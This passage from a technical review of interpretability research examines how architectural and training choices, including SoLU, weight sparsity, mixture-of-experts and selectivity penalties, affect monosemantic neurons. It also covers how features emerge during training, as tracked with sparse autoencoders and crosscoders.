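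This function shrinks a feature more when it is spread across several neurons. In a layer of four neurons, the input (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 71 per cent of its length. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) has the same length but becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and keeps only 25 per cent of it.

The researchers trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Evaluators spent one or two minutes on each of 60 neurons per model, reading the text on which the neuron was most active. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 per cent with the usual activation function to about 60 per cent with SoLU.

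In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain was smaller. They suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which evaluators can't recognise in two minutes.

SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding layer normalisation after it removed this penalty, and the blinded comparison used models with both. The researchers later realised that the normalisation probably helped by letting the suppressed features through.

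Layer normalisation subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change the result. If four neurons have an activation of 0.18 and four have 0, normalisation turns these values into 1 and −1, just as it would if the first four activations were 1.8. A feature that SoLU has made faint can therefore regain its strength before it reaches the next layer.

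One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". A researcher sorted about a thousand examples that activated it, some chosen by its activation before normalisation and some by its activation after. Among the weakly activating examples, unrelated text was much more common in those chosen by activation after normalisation. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU moved some of the mixing into weak activations, which the evaluators' test ignored. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

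### Why sparse activations aren't enough

In a more extreme attempt, described in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but some neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A confident and correct prediction has a loss of 0, while an even split between two tokens has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

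Their example has one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at 0.69.

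A short calculation extends the example to n features, of which the neuron responds to k:

L = ln n − H(k/n), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

H measures how much information the neuron's state carries. It is largest when the neuron is on for half of the inputs. With 1,000 features, a neuron that responds to one feature lowers the loss by 0.008, while one that responds to 500 features lowers it by 0.69.

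Sharing a neuron between features has no advantage when there are only two features, because a neuron that is on for A and off for B already distinguishes them. With three features, a neuron that responds to one gives the same loss as a neuron that responds to two, so sharing first helps at four features.

In real text, a neuron that is off usually carries little information about the next token. Suppose A and B are equally common and predict different tokens, but most inputs contain neither and are equally likely to be followed by any of the V tokens in the vocabulary. When the neuron is off, the model has to spread its prediction over nearly all V tokens.

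If the neuron responds only to A, the loss is 0 for A and about ln V for B. If it responds to both, the loss is ln 2 for each, or ln 4 in total. Sharing therefore gives a lower total loss once V exceeds 4. With 50,000 tokens, the total is about 10.8 for the dedicated neuron and 1.4 for the shared one. The gap would be smaller in a real model, where other neurons also help predict B's token.

This reaches the same conclusion as Bricken and colleagues, but under a different assumption. In their example, the model can rule out A's token when the neuron is off. Here it can't rule out anything, so two features are enough.

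Adding neurons doesn't remove the preference for polysemantic neurons if only one neuron can be active at a time. With 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, the loss is ln 10, or 2.3, if each neuron represents ten features. The loss is 6.1 if 99 neurons represent one feature each and the last neuron represents the other 901.

These neurons are polysemantic without superposition. Features on the same neuron produce exactly the same activation, so no later layer can separate them. The network represents "A or B" instead of representing A and B as two overlapping features, much as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime.

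Squared error doesn't favour polysemantic neurons in the same way. If the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, both arrangements of the four-feature example have a loss of 0.5. If A occurs in 40 per cent of inputs and the others in 20 per cent each, the loss is 0.40 with a neuron for A alone and 0.47 with a neuron for A and B. Bricken and colleagues also say that, under squared error, monosemantic neurons can have the same loss as polysemantic ones or a lower one.

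They concluded that architectural changes can't make language models fully monosemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders, which they train with squared error. The example supports this conclusion only if a model has fewer neurons than features that help prediction, which is probably true of language models. If every feature could have its own neuron, sharing neurons would not lower the loss.

### Making the weights sparse

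Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited connections as well as activations. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each optimiser step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 activations to be nonzero.

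A limit on connections makes a network less likely to spread a feature across several neurons, because reading a feature from four neurons takes four connections instead of one. The limit does less to prevent two unrelated features from sharing a neuron, since giving them separate neurons might take just as many connections. Sharing takes more connections only if a later layer uses one of the features without the other and has to cancel the second.

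To test the models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss.

In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron is active for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. This task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network.

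The other 32 connections show why a small circuit doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. A neuron can have a clear role in one task and a different one elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked these components on the whole training distribution, some but not all had a single meaning. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little sharing of components between concepts may be the best solution, or that the models are too narrow. The models' hidden layers have thousands of neurons, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

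These weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes this limit as unsolved. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), built as a testbed for interpretability methods, are also small. They have five layers with a width of 256 and were trained on simple children's stories.

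Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined the weights that remain. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

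The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a good rule. The last column counts only rules that reliably passed across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to find the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

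The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Judged by the first column alone, the dense models would seem much more interpretable than they are. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, although some of them have effects too small to measure. The test also examines weights rather than neurons, and a weight can matter in one kind of context even if it connects two polysemantic neurons.

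### Dividing a layer among experts

The mixture-of-experts design, which many large language models already use, produces sparse activity with much less computation. It divides a hidden layer into smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The layer can therefore have many neurons without using most of them for any one token.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a version of the toy compressing network with experts. They gave a dense network 20 dimensions for 100 features and compared it with networks that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell toward one as the number of experts rose.

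Chaudhari and colleagues call the networks with experts "more monosemantic", by which they mean less superposition, not features that line up with neurons. The two are the same in the network with 20 experts, because each expert has only one dimension. In the other networks with experts, a rotation within an expert could still mix the features on its neurons.

The dense network also had a lower loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. In a smaller comparison, with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network represented ten features and the three experts together eight. So the networks with experts had less superposition partly because they left features out. Features in different experts also can't interfere with each other, but the network then depends on the router to choose the right expert.

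Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first looked for useful design choices in transformers trained on records of chess games. Chess is convenient because the moves determine the board position, whose properties serve as a list of features. For each property, they found the neuron that detected it best and calculated that neuron's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. They averaged the scores over all properties.

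Wider hidden layers scored higher. A model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 0.53, while a sparse autoencoder attached to a model with 2,048 neurons reached 0.45 at a similar total size. Sparser activations usually helped too, but the sparsest setting wasn't always the best. A wider layer can score higher because it has more monosemantic neurons, but also because it has more candidates for the best detector of each property. The other neurons don't affect the score, however many meanings they have.

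Yang and colleagues used these results to design MoE-X. Its experts use ReLUs, which leave many neurons at exactly zero, and its router chooses the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would require running every expert instead of only a few, so the router estimates the number from the averages and variances of each expert's weights. The researchers report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

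Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked whether ordinary mixture-of-experts models already have this advantage. They tested 12 language models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers that could use between 1 and 64 neurons and kept the best result from any layer or expert. With a single neuron, the classifiers often scored close to the maximum in the mixture-of-experts models and much lower in the dense ones. The advantage was larger in models that send each token to a smaller fraction of their experts.

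Herbst and colleagues compared two models from the OLMo family to check that the number of parameters didn't explain the result. OLMoE uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, while the dense OLMo-7B uses all seven billion. OLMoE's single neurons still identified the concepts better than OLMo-7B's. This is evidence that routing has an effect, but the researchers compared finished models, which can differ in more than their architecture.

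The comparison also gives the experts an easier task. Each expert's classifier receives only the tokens routed to that expert, which the router has already partly sorted. If the router sends an expert nine examples of a concept for every counterexample, a classifier that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.95. Choosing the best of many experts raises the score further.

A neuron in an expert may therefore be monosemantic only because the router limits which inputs reach it. For example, its weights might make it respond both to closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and to Korean text. If the router never sends Korean text to that expert, the neuron has only one meaning in practice. This is still useful for interpretation, as long as people study the neuron and router together. Herbst and colleagues also interpret whole experts and find that many do a narrow job,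 such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

### Rewarding or penalising selective neurons

Researchers can also change the objective so that training rewards or penalises selective neurons directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this in image classifiers, using the index

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activation for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They added the average index to the loss with a positive or negative weight, so that training lowered or raised selectivity.

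Lowering the neurons' class selectivity caused little loss of accuracy, but raising it made the networks less accurate. A trained classifier therefore doesn't need many neurons that each respond to one class, although such neurons might still help early in training.

This doesn't show that monosemantic neurons are harmful, because a class isn't the same as a feature. In a classifier with 100 classes, a neuron that responds to fur, which appears equally in 20 of them, has an index of 0.68. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars, each a single class, has an index of 0.98. Rewarding selectivity would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. It could also remove neurons for properties that many classes share, which would explain part of the loss in accuracy.

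### Should training encourage or inhibit monosemantic neurons?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that large models perform better partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They identified neurons that respond to French text in Pythia language models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Switching these neurons off raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. However, the larger models might have several monosemantic neurons for French, so that the remaining ones compensate for any that are switched off.

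To find monosemantic neurons during training without a list of features, Wang and colleagues use a score they call the Monosemantic Scale:

φ = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z is the neuron's current activation, z̄ is its average over earlier inputs, and S² is its variance over those inputs. A high score means the activation is unusual for this neuron.

The score measures how rare an activation is, not how many features the neuron responds to. If a neuron's activation is 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is about (1 − p)/p. A neuron that responds to one feature found in 1 per cent of inputs therefore scores 99, as does a neuron that responds to two unrelated features that each occur in 0.5 per cent of inputs and never together.

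Wang and colleagues prove that simply blocking high-scoring activations would make neurons more monosemantic. Their method, Reverse Deactivation, instead aims to make a neuron with a high-scoring activation less active for that input and to train the rest of the network to work without it. They report good results on language, image and physics tasks. But the second aim resembles dropout, so any improvement could come from robustness to missing neurons, even if the neurons don't become more polysemantic.

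In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim about model size. They use another indirect measure, a neuron's bias multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. By this measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. The GPT-2 family doesn't show a consistent trend either.

The measure comes from a toy model in which a neuron's bias must be more negative when more features share the space, and it may not apply to other networks. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic ones had small positive biases, so the measure would rank them in the wrong order. This weakens Yan and colleagues' evidence against a trend and, equally, any evidence for one.

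They then looked at how a single model changes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised the bias measure in earlier layers and lowered it in later ones. Because Llama-2-7B has no biases, they instead measured decorrelation, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. DPO also raised decorrelation. They then added a penalty that makes activations less similar and found that the model learned the preferences better.

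Decorrelation can't distinguish monosemantic neurons from rotated ones, because a rotation leaves the cosine unchanged.

Yan and colleagues also report that their penalty makes activations sparser, but they measure sparsity by the variance across a layer's neurons. By this measure, a layer with four active neurons can count as sparser than a layer with one. For example, the activations (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) have a variance of 0.25, while (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the same norm, has a variance of only 0.19.

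The two sides therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. One penalises rare activations and the other makes activations for different inputs less alike, and a network could benefit from both. Neither counts how many features a neuron responds to, so their experiments don't show whether monosemantic neurons help or harm performance.

### Robustness with non-negative representations

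Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used a measure that depends on the neurons' axes to compare ordinary contrastive learning with non-negative contrastive learning. Both methods train a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. The ordinary loss depends only on the overlaps between representations, so rotating all of them together doesn't change it. The non-negative version applies a ReLU to the network's output, which rules out most rotations.

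For each neuron, the researchers calculated what share of the images that activate it belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this share averaged 1.0 per cent with the ordinary method and 12.3 per cent with the non-negative one. A sparse autoencoder attached to the ordinary network reached 7.2 per cent.

A neuron would score 1 per cent if images from all classes activated it equally often. The ordinary network probably scores so low because its neurons are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every image counts as activating them, however weakly. The non-negative network is more selective, but on average about seven in eight of the images that activate a neuron still come from outside its most common class. Some of these neurons may respond to one property that several classes share, while others may be polysemantic.

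Zhang and colleagues then froze the networks, replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, and trained a linear classifier on the networks' representations. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary | Non-negative | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 63.8 | 60.7 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 60.8 | 58.6 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 48.1 | 45.7 |

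Even when 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, the correct label for a class is about 11 times as common as any single wrong one, so a classifier that doesn't fit the individual errors can still learn. The more selective representations also did better on test images with added noise. With strong noise, the non-negative network reached 33.3 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one 28.9 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a set of much smaller images, the non-negative network was 9.6 points better with 90 per cent wrong labels but 1.8 points worse with correct ones.

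The advantage also held in fine-tuning, where the whole network continues to train on labelled images. Keeping the representation non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points when only 10 per cent of the labelled images were available. For language models, Zhang and colleagues tried a sparse version of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. They report preliminary evidence that it improved Llama-2's performance on new tasks while preserving more of its earlier safety training.

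The results with frozen networks probably don't depend on monosemantic neurons as such. Rotating the non-negative representations would make the neurons polysemantic, but a linear classifier could undo the rotation in its own weights. Trained by ordinary gradient descent from zero weights, it would make exactly the same predictions as before the rotation, even if some training labels were wrong. The gain must therefore come from how the representations lie relative to one another. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that better separated features make a classifier less likely to fit the noise.

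## Observations of networks during training

Most of the experiments so far changed something about training and compared the finished networks. Researchers have also examined ordinary networks at successive checkpoints to see when neurons and features acquire their meanings. They tested individual neurons in image classifiers, but have mostly tracked the latents of sparse autoencoders in language models.

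### Concept detectors in image classifiers

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared neurons with about 1,200 visual concepts, such as objects, parts of objects, textures and colours, using images in which people had labelled the areas that show each concept. A neuron in these networks has an activation at every location in an image, so the researchers selected the 0.5 per cent of locations where it was most active. They divided the overlap between these locations and a concept's labelled area by the total area the two covered. If the result was above 0.04, the neuron counted as a detector for that concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

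This threshold is low, since two areas of the same size score 0.04 when they share only about 8 per cent of their area. But a much higher threshold would exclude good detectors, because if a concept fills 5 per cent of the locations, a neuron's top 0.5 per cent can cover at most a tenth of it.

The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that passes the threshold for several concepts gets only the label of the best match, so a neuron for cats and cars would count as a detector for one of them. In a GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), Bau and colleagues found a neuron that was active for both horses and dogs.

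The score does depend on the neurons' axes, so Bau and colleagues used it to test whether training aligns concepts with individual neurons. They took a layer of 256 neurons from AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise types of scene. When they randomly rotated the layer's activations, 80 per cent fewer concepts had a detector, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Training had therefore aligned concepts with neurons far more often than chance would.

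The researchers scored the same layer at successive checkpoints to see when this happens. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training images. The standard training run lasted 300,000 steps. Neurons in this layer did not start out as texture detectors and later become object detectors.

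### What changed the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues also trained variants of the same network from three other sets of random starting weights, without dropout, or with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples.

| Network | Accuracy on scenes | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats with new starting weights | about 50.0% | Similar number each time |
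| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Clearly fewer |

The network with the highest accuracy had the fewest detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, but they didn't test this. One reason to doubt it is that batch normalisation rescales each neuron separately, so it treats the neurons' axes differently from other directions, as the ReLUs also do.

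The network with dropout had more object detectors, which seems to contradict the argument that dropout favours polysemantic codes. However, dropout acted only on later layers, so any effect on the measured layer was indirect.

When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of neurons in a layer from 256 to 768, the layer had many more detectors, which covered more concepts, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They had also replaced the layers that follow, so width may not be the only cause. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. The researchers suggest that the network couldn't separate any more concepts, or that no others would help it recognise scenes. The additional neurons may also have detected things missing from the list of concepts.

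The training task influenced which concepts had detectors. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contained no colour.

Networks with more object detectors also tended to do better on a new task, in which a linear classifier recognised human actions from their activations. This is probably because the same training produces both detectors and useful information about objects. The detectors' alignment with individual neurons can't have caused the better results, because the classifier would have been just as accurate on rotated activations.

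### Class-selective neurons in the first epoch

Leavitt and Morcos had found that a classifier loses little accuracy if training discourages neurons that respond mainly to one class. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, asked why such neurons appear at all. They trained a ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, they calculated the selectivity index from Leavitt and Morcos's earlier work.

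Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell in the early and middle layers for three to five epochs before slowly levelling off, but it stayed high in the last group of layers, which has to provide class information for the final decision.

To find out whether the network relied on these neurons, the researchers switched off more and more of them, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later, though one of the three groups of layers showed the pattern less clearly. Switching off neurons in random order reduced accuracy even more at every stage of training, so the selective neurons never mattered more than the average neuron in those layers.

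Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers. When they applied the penalty from the start, accuracy was much lower throughout training. When they introduced it after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as without it. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

The penalty was so strong that an average index of 0.35 added 7 to the loss, about the loss from guessing at random among 1,000 classes (ln 1,000, or 6.9). It could therefore have disrupted early training in ways other than removing selective neurons. But strength alone can't explain the result, because the same penalty did little harm when it started after the first epoch, while selectivity was still high. In another run, the researchers switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, and the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs. Suppressing selectivity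 early therefore delays learning, but the damage is permanent only if the penalty continues.

The researchers suggest that selective neurons serve as a crude shortcut. Activations in the first and last layers were much more similar early in training than they were later, which suggests that the whole network was initially close to a linear function. In such a network, later layers could simply pass on class information from earlier ones. The similarity is consistent with this explanation but isn't a test of it.

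The later fall in selectivity doesn't show that neurons became polysemantic, because a monosemantic neuron that responds to a property many classes share, such as fur, also has a lower selectivity index.

### Following latents through training

Tracking features in language models is harder because nobody has a list of concepts comparable to the one for images. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to estimate the features at successive checkpoints. Their main results are for the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-410M, a language model with 154 public checkpoints. They initialized each SAE after the first with the previous SAE's weights, so that each latent could keep its identity from one checkpoint to the next.

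Some latents respond to one token, such as "century", while others respond to a concept expressed by several tokens, such as user authentication. Token latents were present even before training. An untrained model already gives every token its own random embedding, which makes different occurrences of the same token similar.

Concept latents formed gradually. For each latent, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most in the final model. They then measured how similar the model's activations for these tokens were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with randomly chosen tokens. For token latents, the similarity was high from the start. For concept latents, it began low, rose and levelled off. Most of the similarity curves were smooth, whereas some toy networks go through transitions marked by sudden drops in loss.

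The latents' directions also moved closer to their final directions during training. They kept changing after the latents' meanings had settled, so a feature can keep its meaning while the network changes the direction that represents it.

Starting each SAE from the previous one could have created some of this continuity. To check, the researchers also worked backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern. They acknowledge that tracking can still fail. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, and in one GPT-2 model they tested, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which made the latents hard to follow.

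### A latent for "firm"

Before training, one latent in Pythia-410M was active for the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between about 5,000 and 11,000 steps, companies were more common among the examples that activated it, but it was still active for "firm" in text about a firm mattress. In the final model, after 143,000 steps, all the examples shown were about companies.

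If word forms count as features, this latent wasn't polysemantic at the start, and neither is a neuron for the word "bank". Xu and colleagues say latents for ambiguous words sometimes narrow to the most prominent meaning in this way, but they give only this example and don't count how often it happens.

The change probably reflects learning in the model, because separating the two senses requires using context, which an untrained model has not learned to do. But the SAE also changed between checkpoints, so the model may have represented the two senses separately for some time before the SAE assigned this latent to one of them. The example also doesn't show whether any neuron narrowed in the same way.

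### Mixed languages early and late

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They examined layer 12 of 24 at six checkpoints, from step 10 to the final step, 988,240, and trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents on each. The text for the SAEs was half English and half Japanese.

For each latent, the researchers collected the texts that activated it most strongly, up to 50. They classed a latent as English or Japanese if at least 90 per cent of this text was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. For 100 latents per checkpoint, they read the texts and judged whether the latent responded to a single token, to a concept or to nothing recognisable.

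Most latents were mixed early in training, fewer were mixed in the middle, and the proportion rose again towards the end. At step 100, mixed latents were active on seemingly random fragments of text. In the middle of training, many latents responded to one token in one language, such as "known" in English or the word for "equipment" in Japanese. In the final model, one mixed latent was active when a text defined a term, in either language, and another when a text described the smell, colour or state of a substance.

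The early mixing follows almost automatically from the method. If a latent is active on random tokens and half of the text is in each language, its 50 examples will almost never be 90 per cent English or 90 per cent Japanese. The late mixing is more informative, because the model must produce similar activations for different words with related meanings. Counting only the languages that activate a latent would classify both kinds as equally mixed, although the late ones have a single meaning.

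Inaba and colleagues found that latents without a recognisable meaning became steadily less common during training. This differs from Xu and colleagues' finding that token latents exist from the beginning. The two teams used different models, SAEs and ways of classifying latents, any of which could explain the difference. Inaba and colleagues trained a new SAE for each checkpoint. This prevented earlier SAEs from influencing later ones, but it meant the team couldn't follow a particular latent over time.

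### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the problem of matching latents between SAEs. It is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads several sets of activations at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, using a layer near the middle of each model. For a given token, let aₜ be the layer's activations at checkpoint t. The crosscoder computes

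f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

where f contains the latents, σ is an activation function that keeps most of them at zero, and âₜ is the reconstruction of aₜ. The latents are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrix Dₜ, whose columns are the latents' directions. A penalty on the latents' contributions shortens a direction at checkpoints where the latent isn't useful. The length of a latent's direction at each checkpoint therefore shows when the model represents the feature.

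Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, weakened suddenly at around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and grew, either gradually or abruptly, reaching full strength at various later times.

Ge and colleagues report that most of the latents that emerged during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 come from before step 10,000. A latent that forms at step 1,000 and remains until the end is present at 21 checkpoints (66 per cent), while one that forms at step 10,000 can be present at only 12 (38 per cent). So most of these latents must have formed within the first few thousand steps and remained for most of training.

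The researchers also found that the latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions afterward, which they describe as a drastic shift. This may not mean much for latents that emerge at about that time, because their vectors had almost no length beforehand and so may have been mostly noise. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other.

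More complex features tended to appear later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 to 5 and found a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each was strongest, so complexity accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for three types of latent in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that detect a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

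A crosscoder can't easily show a latent that changes its meaning, because each latent has the same activation at every checkpoint. The change in the latent for "firm" would probably appear as two latents, one for the word in any sense, which fades, and one for companies, which forms. Results about how often features shift or narrow therefore depend partly on the tracking method.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints and measured how much each latent affected the model's answers at each checkpoint. One latent detected the letters "ans" in unrelated words such as "vans". Its share of the total effect across three checkpoints was 0.53 after 1 billion tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. Latents from later in training responded to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. The change from single tokens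 to groups continued after the model's accuracy on the task had levelled off.

### A check without autoencoders

The three phases that Xu and colleagues describe also appear without sparse autoencoders. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a model's representation of a word at each checkpoint with the one at the end of training. In Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo3, a newer family, the similarity was roughly constant at first, then rose and levelled off.

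In the Pythia models, the rise began well after 1 billion tokens, and the plateau came after 100 billion. The models began to prefer correct grammatical forms much earlier, by about 100 million tokens, such as "I love books" over "I love book".

Because every checkpoint is compared with the final one, the similarity must end at 1, so only the timing and shape of its rise are informative. The same is true of Xu and colleagues' comparison of directions. Neither measurement shows how many meanings a neuron has, since a word's representation can stabilize while the neurons that respond to it remain polysemantic.

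### Differences between layers

Bau and colleagues found that the first two convolutional layers of AlexNet mostly detected colours and textures, while the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. They also showed people the 15 images that activated each neuron most, with the most active areas highlighted, and asked whether a description from an earlier study fitted most of the images. The table gives the proportion of neurons for which it did.

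| Layer | Neurons | With a fitting description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% |
| 2 | 256 | 49% |
| 3 | 384 | 64% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% |

Neurons in later layers were generally easier to describe. Part of the difference may come from the observers. When a second group of people judged the same descriptions, they agreed most often about the fifth layer, possibly because objects are easier to name than shapes and textures. The test also used only the strongest activations, a weakness it shares with the evaluation of the SoLU models.

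Class selectivity also changes unevenly with depth. In the trained ResNet-50, the last group of layers was the most selective. Within each of the last two groups, later layers were more selective than earlier ones, but in an early group the order was reversed.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that word forms cause more of the overlap in GPT-2's early layers than in its later ones. If features are meanings, a simple count of polysemantic neurons would therefore exaggerate any decline with depth, so comparisons between layers of language models have to allow for word forms. Xu and colleagues found that latents formed in similar ways at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Pythia-410M, but they did not compare how many meanings neurons had.

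### How much the latents reveal

All the SAE and crosscoder results depend on whether the latents correspond to features that the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that gives a reason for caution. SAEs whose directions were constrained to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Such evaluations measure, for example, how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active, or how editing activations along its direction changes the output.

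A good score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the directions in which the model represents its features. This matters most for claims about a single checkpoint, such as that a model has a feature for user authentication after a certain number of steps. Differences between checkpoints are better evidence, because a weakness shared by all the SAEs can't easily explain why meanings change in a consistent order. The comparison by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also supports the general timing without using latents. But the number of features, when each one appears and how its direction changes depend more on the SAE.

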